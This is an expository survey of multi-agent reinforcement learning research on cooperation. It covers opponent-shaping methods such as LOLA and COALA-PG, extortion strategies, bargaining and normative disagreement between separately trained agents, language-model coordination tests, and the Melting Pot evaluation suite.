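Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An independent learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁, as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it will get after the other agent has taken its next learning step. To a first approximation, this gives the update:

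θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ·∇₁V₁ + δη·(∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

- δ·∇₁V₁ is the independent learner's ordinary step, of size δ.
- ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's return would change if agent 2's policy changed.
- ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 2's learning step would change if agent 1's policy changed.
- η is the size of the learning step that agent 1 expects agent 2 to take.

The last term therefore moves agent 1 towards policies that will teach agent 2 to behave in ways that benefit agent 1.

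The payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4 show why this leads to tit-for-tat. When one player defects, that player gains 1 and the other loses 3. In a single round, agent 2 loses 1 by cooperating whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 has no influence over what agent 2 learns and the last term is zero.

In the repeated game, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability a after agent 2 has cooperated, and with probability b after agent 2 has defected. Cooperating costs agent 2 one point now and brings back 3γ(a − b) in the next round, where γ is the discount factor. Agent 2's incentive to cooperate is therefore:

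−1 + 3γ(a − b)

Agent 1 can strengthen this incentive by raising a or lowering b. Because agent 1 gains 3 each time agent 2 cooperates, the last term of the update pushes a towards 1 and b towards 0, the values that define tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, agent 2 gains by cooperating if γ exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as before. Independent learners lack this term and drift towards defection.

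The researchers had not built in tit-for-tat, and according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026) they were surprised when it appeared. In their version of the repeated dilemma, each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent, while independent learners averaged −1.98. When LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from play, their average fell to −1.17.

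Foerster and colleagues also asked whether a selfish owner would choose LOLA. The table shows what the learner on the left earns per round:

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more against either partner, so two selfish owners choosing between these learning rules would both pick it and both do well. They would avoid the dilemma of the two companies choosing between agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect. A more elaborate learner that anticipated a LOLA opponent's learning earned −1.17 against LOLA, so it gained nothing from the extra foresight.

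In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while independent learners took coins indiscriminately. Under the derived payoffs, this share yields 0.6 points per pair of coins, compared with 1 for full cooperation and 0 for indiscriminate collecting.

These agents could read each other's policy parameters. They also needed to know each other's rewards and learning rules, which a rival has little reason to disclose. When Foerster and colleagues made the agents estimate each other's parameters from observed behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60 per cent, which earned each pair only 0.2 points.

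### Later shaping methods

When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) uses a game from earlier work to show the harm this can do. Two players choose numbers x and y, and receive −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y. Independent learners settle where x + y = 1, for a total payoff of 0. Each LOLA agent raises its own number because it expects the other to lower its number in response. With η = 0.1, they settle where x + y is about 1.31, for a total of about −0.82.

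In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to produce an update for each player that correctly anticipates the other's. The agents earned close to the best possible total in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though they did not learn tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues also proved that learners who anticipate each other correctly can still leave stable solutions. LOLA's false assumption therefore cannot fully explain its trouble in games like Hutter's.

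Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats each whole episode as one step of a larger game. A second, higher-level policy chooses how the agent will play the next episode. It learns by trial and error which choices steer the other learner in the agent's favor, without needing a model of the other's learning rule.

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation needed for shaping by avoiding the need to calculate the effects of whole learning steps. A LOQA agent assumes that the other agent picks an action more often when it expects a higher return from it, so it shapes the other agent by changing those returns. On a three-by-three Coin Game, two LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points, close to the 0.35 of two pure cooperators. Against a constant defector, a LOQA agent lost only 0.05 on average.

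The earlier successes did not carry over to larger grids. Aghajohari and colleagues required agents both to cooperate with each other and to resist a defector. M-FOS and POLA, an improved version of LOLA, failed this test in every run on grids larger than three by three. LOQA passed in every run up to six by six and failed one of three runs at seven by seven. The payoffs per coin were the same on every grid, but on a larger grid an agent has to take more steps to punish a theft and is less likely to discover punishment by acting at random. As in Wolfpack, difficulty of learning can prevent cooperation even when the incentives stay the same.

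### Extortion as a route to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why shaping leads to cooperation, starting with extortion.

Suppose agent 1 cooperates half the time after agent 2 cooperates, and never after agent 2 defects. Each agent gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With little discounting, agent 2 averages about 1 a round if it always defects. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.5 and agent 1 averages 3.5. A partner that learns only to raise its own return will therefore learn to always cooperate, and will earn half of what it would have earned against tit-for-tat. William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies of this kind in 2012.

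When two extortioners play each other, they soon stop cooperating and get a payoff of about 1 each. But each gives the other a reason to change, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by an average of 1.5 in the next round. If both keep learning, both become more generous.

Meulemans and colleagues found that in the repeated dilemma, learning-aware agents, which take the other agent's learning into account, learned to extort independent learners, even when they started out always defecting. Two trained extortioners learned to cooperate when they played each other. Agents also learned to cooperate in groups that mixed independent and learning-aware agents, but groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Without independent learners to observe, they had no chance to discover that their behaviour could change what others learned.

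The same account explains LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates an independent learner that starts from the other agent's current policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the real opponent, and the agent responds to both. If it looks many steps ahead, the resemblance disappears and only the incentive to extort remains. Two LOLA agents that looked 20 steps ahead did badly. To confirm the reason, Meulemans and colleagues trained a new independent learner against one of the resulting policies and found that the policy extorted the learner.

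Their own method, COALA-PG, needs no access to the other agent's parameters, rewards or learning rule. The agent's memory spans many episodes, so it can observe the other agent learning. Assigning credit is difficult because an independent learner usually updates its policy after a batch of parallel games. One action in one game barely affects the update, but the update then affects every game in the next batch. COALA-PG credits each action with its effect on all those later games. The M-FOS learning rule gives too much weight to the current episode, and when used with the same neural network as COALA-PG, it led whole groups to defect.

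Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which players can freeze each other for a few steps. Compared with agents trained with earlier methods, agents trained with COALA-PG in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly, froze each other less and collected more apples. When paired with independent learners, they got those learners to do more of the cleaning, but the learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the earlier methods. An extorted partner can therefore be better off than one stuck in mutual defection, although it gets the smaller share of the gain.

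### Partners who adapt within a game

Many deployed agents no longer change their parameters, so other agents cannot shape their training. But an agent with memory can still adapt during a game. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of adaptation can take the place of the independent learners.

Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds and remembered the whole game so far. Each agent played half of its training games against another learner and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. Each agent learned from its own reward alone, and the learners came to cooperate with each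 other.

Cooperation collapsed into defection when learners either never met the fixed strategies in training or knew from the start whom they were playing. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to infer the partner's strategy from its moves, so the partner cannot influence it through that inference.

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages:

1. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
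2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, exploiting its readiness to adapt.
3. They trained two of the extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative.

The final agents adapt quickly within a game, which makes them open to extortion, and slowly across games, which lets them learn to extort.

This method is much simpler than LOLA because it uses ordinary reinforcement learning and requires no knowledge of the partner. But Weis and colleagues tested it only in the repeated matrix game, where five numbers describe any strategy with a one-round memory, and drawing these numbers at random produces a useful variety of partners. In Cleanup, a network with random parameters would mostly wander. Researchers would have to choose what counts as a varied set of partners there, and the method's success may depend on that choice.

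### Taking the partner's place

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, returned to the amTFT approach, in which an agent switches between a cooperative and a hostile policy. Their method, RQA, does not require the partner's rewards or any training before the two agents meet.

The agent learns to estimate its own return, Q, from the situation, its own action and the partner's action. It also learns to predict the partner's reply to each action it might take. It estimates the partner's return by swapping the two actions in Q, as if it were in the partner's place. The cooperative policy maximises the agent's own estimated return plus a multiple of the partner's, and the hostile policy maximises the agent's own estimated return minus a multiple of the partner's.

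With payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 4 and equal weights, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate, the cooperative policy assigns 3 + 3 = 6 to cooperating and 4 + 0 = 4 to defecting. The hostile policy assigns 0 to cooperating and 4 to defecting. If the agent expects its partner to defect, the cooperative policy still favors cooperating, which is worth 0 + 4 = 4, over defecting, which is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so a defector can exploit it. In a test against a selfish learner trained with PPO, an agent with only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 a round and its partner earned 3.7.

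The full agent therefore keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it expects from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a set number of steps. The next table shows the combined rewards when this agent and a PPO learner trained together from scratch. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and a player can gain by naming a slightly lower number than the other.

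| Game | Best possible total | Two PPO learners | PPO learner with RQA agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 16.8 |

In CleanUp-Lite, punishment was less useful. Two PPO learners had a combined reward of 14. A PPO learner paired with the switching agent reached 16, but one paired with an agent that had only the cooperative policy reached 18. The switching agent tried to freeze players about twice as often as the purely cooperative one, and a frozen partner cannot clean. The ranking is uncertain because there were only five runs and they varied widely. Morri and colleagues argue that punishment has less to correct in this game because the main difficulty is coordinating the work.

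RQA works without shared rewards only in the sense that no reward passes between the agents. Its cooperative policy maximises its own return plus an estimate of the partner's, which is close to the reward sharing of the previous section, except that reward sharing uses the partner's actual reward. The switching rule makes the agent hard to exploit, and as in amTFT, the designers wrote that rule themselves.

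*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) has a similar limitation. It trains a neural network to act as a learning rule. After each match, the network uses the agent's own experience and payoffs to adjust the agent's policy. The rule ranked first on average in a tournament against established shaping methods in four matrix games and the Coin Game, without seeing its opponents' parameters or rewards. But when the rule trained against itself, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of their two returns, so its cooperation with copies of itself is not purely the result of self-interest.

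### More than two players

Nearly all the successes so far come from two-player games, and most of those games are symmetric. Morri and colleagues tested unequal payoffs, but in their prisoner's dilemma both players still ranked the four outcomes in the same order. They chose two-player games because a player who suffers a defection then knows who defected and can punish that player.

Advantage Alignment, a method by Juan Duque and colleagues, works with more players. An agent's advantage, A, is how much better an action is for it than its usual behaviour in the same situation. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets it out, agent i learns from this adjusted advantage at step t:

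Aᵢ*(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ · Σⱼ [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k)] · Aⱼ(t)

The outer sum runs over the other agents j, the inner one over earlier steps k, and β sets the strength of shaping. If events so far have gone well for agent i, the bracket is positive and the agent learns to favour actions that help the others. If events have gone badly, it learns to favour actions that hurt the others. The formula thus expresses reciprocity, and it also works with continuous actions and agents that see only part of the game.

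But the bracketed term is the same for every j, so if one player in a five-player game robs agent i, the formula gives agent i an incentive to hurt all four others. Defection in a large repeated dilemma has the same fault, since it hurts every other player, not just the offender.

Large groups may need information about individuals instead. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares two shaping methods, one of them LOLA, with agents that judge each other by direct experience and gossip. In a game where ten agents could donate to one another, the agents with reputations did clearly better. The reputation method's designers made the comparison in a single simple game, so it is only weak evidence against shaping in groups.

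### Shaping for one's own benefit

A shaping agent tries to raise its own return, and cooperation is only one way to do that. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with an independent learner, both did better than two independent learners, but the LOLA agent took more of the gain. Meulemans and colleagues' agents even extorted their partners. Shaping therefore produces fair cooperation most reliably when both agents can shape, and a shaping agent can exploit one that merely learns from its own reward.

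Owners may also have reason to choose a learning rule that leaves everyone worse off. Hutter compared LOLA with SOS, a method that weakens the shaping term where it would disturb a stable solution. In the game with the numbers x and y, two SOS learners earned more than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. LOLA was the better choice against either opponent, so choosing between the two rules was itself a prisoner's dilemma, unlike choosing between LOLA and independent learning in the repeated dilemma.

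Hutter also studied agents that could both predict each other's decisions and shape each other's learning. These agents reliably cooperated in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, each agent tried to teach the other to swerve by driving straight, and sometimes both drove straight and crashed. Steering the other player works in the prisoner's dilemma because each player wants the other to cooperate and can offer cooperation in return. In Chicken, each player most wants the other to be the only one who swerves, so two agents that are equally good at pressing for this can both end up with the worst payoff.

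## Several ways to cooperate: bargaining and independently trained agents

Two agents that are both willing to cooperate can still fail if each has learned a different way of cooperating. This failure can't occur in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one cooperative outcome. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues argue that research on sequential social dilemmas has inherited this limitation.

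They begin with Schelling's example of a house sale. A buyer who can prove that he has no authority to pay more than $16,000 forces the seller to accept that price. But if the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000, there is no sale, even if both would have been happy with a price in between. A trained agent resembles such a bargainer. Its policy fixes in advance how it weighs its owner's interests against those of others, and another developer's agent may weigh them differently. The argument runs as follows:

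1. In Gathering, Wolfpack and the Coin Game, as in the prisoner's dilemma, there is one cooperative outcome that all players can accept. In the Coin Game, each player takes only coins of its own colour.
2. Developers who train agents separately for such a game can expect those agents to cooperate in the same way.
3. Many real conflicts have several outcomes that beat no agreement, and the parties rank them differently. Governments may all want a climate treaty but disagree about who should cut emissions most.
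4. In such conflicts, separate training can produce agents committed to different outcomes, which then do badly together.
5. A method that succeeds in the first kind of game may therefore fail in the second.

Stastny and colleagues note that others in international relations, law and evolutionary game theory had made the same complaint about the prisoner's dilemma. The first premise holds fairly well for the three named games. The wolves in Wolfpack did learn two ways of hunting together, but neither wolf has a reason to prefer one over the other.

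The draft calls the harder kind of game a mixed-motive coordination problem. The game must have at least two equilibria, each best by a different welfare criterion (a rule for ranking outcomes by how good they are for the players jointly). The result must also be inefficient if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, meaning some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for neither.

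### Bach or Stravinsky

In the standard example, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues use an unequal version, with the payoff of player 1, the Bach lover, first in each cell:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

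This is not a social dilemma, because nobody can gain by going to a different concert from the other. In the repeated game the players can also alternate, which brings them 3 and 1.5 on average. Three common welfare criteria each favour a different arrangement:

| Criterion | Always Bach (4, 1) | Alternate (3, 1.5) | Always Stravinsky (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum of payoffs) | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
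| Nash (product of gains over no agreement) | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Egalitarian (smaller payoff) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Each of the three criteria is defensible but has a drawback. The utilitarian and egalitarian criteria assume that a point is worth the same to both players. Doubling all of player 2's payoffs would not change that player's preferences, but the utilitarian criterion would then rank the three arrangements equally, and the egalitarian criterion would select alternating instead. The Nash criterion avoids this problem, but it can leave a player worse off when there is more to share.

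*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, traces the difficulty to asymmetric games. It points out that if the payoffs were 3, 2 for Bach and 2, 3 for Stravinsky, the players could toss a coin that both can see. Each would expect 2.5, which is acceptable under any impartial criterion. Asymmetric games offer no such obvious compromise, though impartial criteria still rule out some demands. A player choosing between (15, 10) and (1, 11) cannot defend the second on impartial grounds, because swapping its payoffs gives (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). But several defensible demands usually remain, and normative disagreement arises when developers train their agents on different ones.

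### Agents from separate training runs

Agents trained together settle on one way to cooperate as they learn, which can hide the problem. To expose it, Stastny and colleagues tested agents both in self-play, against the partners they trained with, and in cross-play, against agents from other training runs. They used two methods that had produced cooperation in social dilemmas: LOLA, which anticipates its partner's learning, and a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent whose cooperative policy can follow any chosen welfare criterion. One group of tit-for-tat agents was utilitarian and the other was inequity-averse, which in this game means preferring the 2, 2 outcome. They trained each method 40 times.

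| Agents in repeated Bach or Stravinsky | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Almost every pair of LOLA agents trained together found a good arrangement, whether always Bach, always Stravinsky or alternating. When paired with agents from other runs, they earned about half as much. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs all cooperated.

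The draft attributes LOLA's losses to punishment. An agent that has learned to retaliate against departures from its own arrangement will punish a partner that follows a different one, and the partner may retaliate in turn.

The tit-for-tat agents scored zero for a simpler reason. One kept choosing Bach and the other kept choosing Stravinsky. The follow-up paper notes that neither treated the other's choice as defection. These agents punish a partner that gains by deviating, and a partner that chooses a different concert gains nothing. The result was the same when the players swapped criteria. In one arrangement, player 1 insisted on the equal outcome and player 2 on the one with the larger total, so each insisted on the outcome that favoured the other.

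### Mistaking fairness for theft

Punishment did occur in a variant of the Coin Game that Stastny and colleagues designed for the follow-up. Two coins appear at a time. The players can collect the first only by stepping onto it together, which gives the largest total payoff but benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the second. Utilitarian agents always go for the shared coin, while inequity-averse agents sometimes let the disadvantaged player take the other coin. A utilitarian tit-for-tat agent treats this as defection and punishes it by waiting, so neither player collects the shared coin.

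Each pair receives a score from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best possible result by at least one of the two criteria. In cross-play, utilitarian pairs scored 0.82 and inequity-averse pairs 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.92 when the disadvantaged player was utilitarian, but only 0.12 when the criteria were swapped. The higher score is probably because a disadvantaged utilitarian never takes the extra coins its partner would allow, so there is nothing to punish. Normative disagreement therefore harms cooperation most when one agent claims something that the other's criterion forbids.

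The LOLA results in this game are less informative. Nearly all the agents learned something close to the egalitarian outcome, so there was little disagreement to test.

Mutual punishment can also be permanent. Suppose each agent follows its own criterion until its partner first departs from that criterion, then always takes whatever action most limits the partner's payoff. This policy is optimal by the agent's own criterion if its partner shares that criterion. Stastny and colleagues prove that in some repeated games, two such agents with different criteria end up punishing each other forever.

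### Do existing games already cover this?

Defenders of sequential social dilemmas can reply that the 2017 definition allows a game to have more than one cooperative outcome. The draft concedes this, and the modified Coin Game is both a sequential social dilemma and a bargaining problem. Cleanup also has an element of bargaining, since each agent would rather harvest while others clean.

This reply is correct about the definition, but the usual analysis still hides the problem. Suppose half the policies in a researcher's cooperative set insist on Bach and half insist on Stravinsky. Random pairs would match half the time, and the two players would average 1.5 and 0.75, less than they would get from either cooperative outcome. The empirical payoff matrix would then show a low reward for mutual cooperation, but not that the set contained two incompatible kinds of it.

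A second reply is that a bargaining game already existed. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) introduced Allelopathic Harvest several months before the draft. Players eat ripe berries and can replant unripe ones in another colour. Berries ripen faster when more of the field shares their colour, so everyone benefits from a field of one colour. But each player earns 2 for each berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, so groups with different favourites want the field to be different colours.

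Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, give the rules for a version with three colours and sixteen players, of whom eight prefer red and eight green. A berry's chance of ripening is proportional to the number of berries of its colour, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as a field in equal thirds. If the players share the crop equally, and one unit is a player's share of the berries from a field in thirds, the payoffs are:

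| Field | Player who prefers red | Player who prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| All red | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 6 |
| Half red, half green | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Equal thirds | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Each group does better in a field of the other's colour than in a divided one, as in Bach or Stravinsky. Planting also creates a social dilemma, because it takes time that a player could spend eating. In Köster and colleagues' version, agents no longer found planting worthwhile once about 58 per cent of the berries were the same colour.

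The agents could resolve conflicting colour preferences. In one long run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each group at first planted its own favourite colour. The blue group and then the yellow group switched to planting red, the largest group's favourite. When the field was all yellow from the start, agents learned to leave it yellow, although most preferred another colour.

Allelopathic Harvest is a counterexample to the claim that researchers had ignored conflicts of this kind. It is weaker evidence against the rest of the argument, because Köster and colleagues' agents all learned in the same population and could adjust to one another over millions of steps. Melting Pot does test agents alongside unfamiliar ones. In one scenario, four agents that prefer red join twelve that plant green, and their only sensible course is to plant green too. This tests whether agents can recognise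 and accept an existing convention, but not whether two developers' agents can agree on a new one. The default game is also symmetric, with eight players on each side, which makes it the easier kind of bargaining problem.

### Tests with language models

Recent tests with language models show that conflicting preferences make coordination harder, but the tests rarely involve conflicting ideas of fairness. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models short scenarios based on matrix games. When two copies of the same model played without communicating, they chose the same option in 80 per cent of pure coordination games, where their interests did not conflict. In games like Bach or Stravinsky they did so only 47 per cent of the time, about what coin tosses would achieve, with individual models ranging from 23 to 68 per cent. Across all the games, pairing different models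 lowered the rate of socially best outcomes by six percentage points. But all the games were symmetric, and in every game except Chicken the same outcomes were best by the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian criteria.

The results in Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, seem to point the other way. Across 25 models, coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 per cent, and cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. On these figures, the choice of model matters far more in the prisoner's dilemma. However, the coordination figures pool several games, and the models played repeated rounds, which gave them time to adjust. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs playing repeated Bach or Stravinsky also coordinated better in later rounds. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B remained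 largely uncoordinated.

An obvious compromise can help players agree even in a single round. In the Bargaining Table, a game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), two players at different places on a board each decide who should get each disk, and both are penalized for any disk they disagree about. With ten disks, there are 1,024 ways to agree. A language model playing against recorded human choices did about as well as a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. Many real disputes have no feature like distance to suggest a division.

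The 2024 Concordia contest, in which language-model agents met unfamiliar partners, included scenarios about haggling over prices and choosing a pub with friends. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, found that agents scored lower in scenarios that required negotiation, coordination or following conventions. The organisers scored agents using their own prior knowledge of which behaviour counted as cooperative in each scenario. This let them avoid comparing the players' welfare, but it left out disputes about what cooperation requires.

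### Flexibility and its price

Developers could avoid normative disagreement by agreeing on a welfare criterion before training. That is easy for a concert game, but Stastny and colleagues expect full agreement to be impractical for complex systems. Their alternative is to let each agent announce the criteria it is willing to follow. If the lists overlap, the agents pick a shared criterion at random. If not, each follows its own default. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 prefers the utilitarian criterion and player 2 the inequity-averse one, so the main choices are:

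| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 insists on the larger total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that accepts both criteria is robust, because it can reach an agreement with any of these partners. It is also exploitable, because a partner that insists on its preferred criterion gets it. The payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, with insisting equivalent to driving straight. In pure coordination games, where the players don't care which option they settle on, accepting every option has no downside.

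The follow-up paper builds the same flexibility into an agent that does not need to announce anything. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether the behaviour fits another criterion on its list. If so, it draws a criterion from the list again. It punishes only behaviour that fits no listed criterion. In the modified Coin Game, making one agent flexible raised the score of the worst mixed pairing from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But the designer must list the acceptable criteria in advance, and the agent must know its partner's rewards. An agent that accepts both criteria also ends up following its partner's criterion whenever the partner accepts only one.

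No policy design can avoid this trade-off entirely. In the concert game, an egalitarian player 2 lets a like-minded player 1 earn a payoff of 2 per round. If player 1 could earn more than that with some other policy, player 2 would be exploitable. Likewise, a utilitarian player 1 that can't be exploited never lets player 2 earn more than 1. When two such unexploitable players meet, player 1 therefore earns at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, which is better than nothing but worse than either agreement.

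*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how agents might secure that much. The players are programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default demand, but if the defaults clash and both programs accept the same improvement, they switch to it. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, no player loses by being willing to accept an improvement that gives each side the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the concert game those payoffs are again 2 and 1. Player 2 can safely concede 2 to player 1, because player 1 would get 2 even in player 2's favourite outcome, so the concession gives player 1 no extra reason to hold out.

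This guarantee covers only part of the possible gain, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may fail to agree on anything better. It also requires readable code and programs that can recognise each other's willingness to renegotiate. The agents in Melting Pot and the Coin Game have neither.

Outside help and communication have had mixed effects on language models. Cobben and colleagues told models that a trusted mediator was privately recommending an action to each player, and the rate of socially best outcomes rose by 31 percentage points across all their games. In Chicken, however, messages and contracts made outcomes worse. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight, and the crash rate rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts.

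## Melting Pot: testing agents with strangers

During training, agents adapt to one another over millions of steps, so their scores don't measure losses like those that Stastny and colleagues' LOLA agents suffered with partners from other runs. Training scores are even less informative in a purely competitive game, where one player's gain is another's loss and the average is zero however well the agents play.

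Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, proposed testing agents on material kept out of training, as other branches of machine learning do with their systems. Researchers test image classifiers on new pictures, for example, because a classifier may simply have memorised the ones it learned from. New tests for reinforcement learning agents usually take far more work to create, since making each one is a little like designing a new video game. But when several agents share a world, each is part of the others' environment, so a designer can create a new task by replacing some of the players and leaving the map and the rules alone.

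Melting Pot, the suite that DeepMind built on this idea, has its own vocabulary, which Leibo and colleagues condense into an equation:

Substrate + background population = scenario

The substrate is the physical world and its rules. The background population is a set of pre-trained agents, or bots, that the agents under test have never met. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario, which researchers may use only for testing.

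Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that does not know whether its cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and rival makes. The proportion may also change from day to day. DeepMind's announcement, *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), contrasts changes in the behaviour of others on the road with physical changes such as the weather, and calls the social changes at least as important and much less studied.

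### The protocol

Each substrate is a Markov game for two to sixteen players, who are not told the rules. In most substrates, a player sees raw pixels covering nine squares ahead, one behind and five to either side.

Researchers may train agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, and may let agents see one another's rewards during training. During the test, agents have only their own view and their memory of the episode, and they do no further training. Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent could not take part in its original form because it needs its partner's rewards while it plays. Researchers train agents separately for each substrate, so Melting Pot does not measure whether an agent can apply what it learned in one game to another.

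Training produces a focal population, the agents under test. In a scenario with N places, focal agents fill m of them and bots fill the rest. The score is the focal per-capita return:

R̄ = (1/m) · Σᵢ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ]

Here Rᵢ is player i's total reward in an episode, and E is the average over many episodes, each with newly drawn players. The marker cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, so the bots' rewards don't count toward the score. If four focal agents earn 0, 0, 60 and 60 while three bots earn 100 each, the score is 30.

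Scenarios differ in how they mix the two populations:

- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots. In one Clean Up scenario (Clean Up is Melting Pot's seven-player version of Cleanup), four focal agents share the orchard with three bots that never clean. The test is whether cooperation among the four survives.
- In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal agents, who usually have to recognise the local convention and fit in with it.
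- In universalization mode there are no bots. The tester draws one policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every place, to answer the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

A few scenarios split the places evenly.

The random draws hurt a group whose agents have settled on fixed jobs. Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up, and two of them learn to clean while five learn to harvest. The group does well in training, where all seven are always present. In the scenario with three free-riding bots, the tester fills each of the four focal places by an independent draw from the seven. The chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or 26 per cent, and in those episodes the river stays dirty. Universalization mode is worse still, because all the focal places go to harvesters five times out of seven and all go to cleaners the other two.

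Leibo and colleagues intended this, because they want agents that divide the work during the episode by watching what the others do, not agents whose roles were fixed in training. Their own trained agents often failed the test. One group in Clean Up averaged 188.6 points per agent in training, but 13.5 when every player was a copy of one member. In a game about keeping two cycles of chemical reactions going, another group's average fell from 237.9 to 1.5.

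The bots' rewards do not count towards the main score, but Leibo and colleagues suggest also reporting them and how equally the bots share them. A fleet of cars that gets its own passengers home faster by holding up everyone else would do well on the main score but badly on the bots' rewards.

### Building the strangers

To be useful as a stranger, a bot must keep behaving in a particular way among agents it has never met. Leibo and colleagues decide what each bot should do, train it with a reward that produces this behaviour, and then run 10 to 30 trial episodes, rejecting bots that fail.

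The second step is easier than the task the focal agents face, because the designer can reward any event the game records. For example, a bot for the prisoner's dilemma can earn points for picking up "defect" tokens, regardless of their payoff in the real game. Some bots are instead shaped by the bots they train with. In one version of Harvest, the raiders earned nothing for attacking but trained beside bots that did, and they became quick to shoot while still mainly seeking apples.

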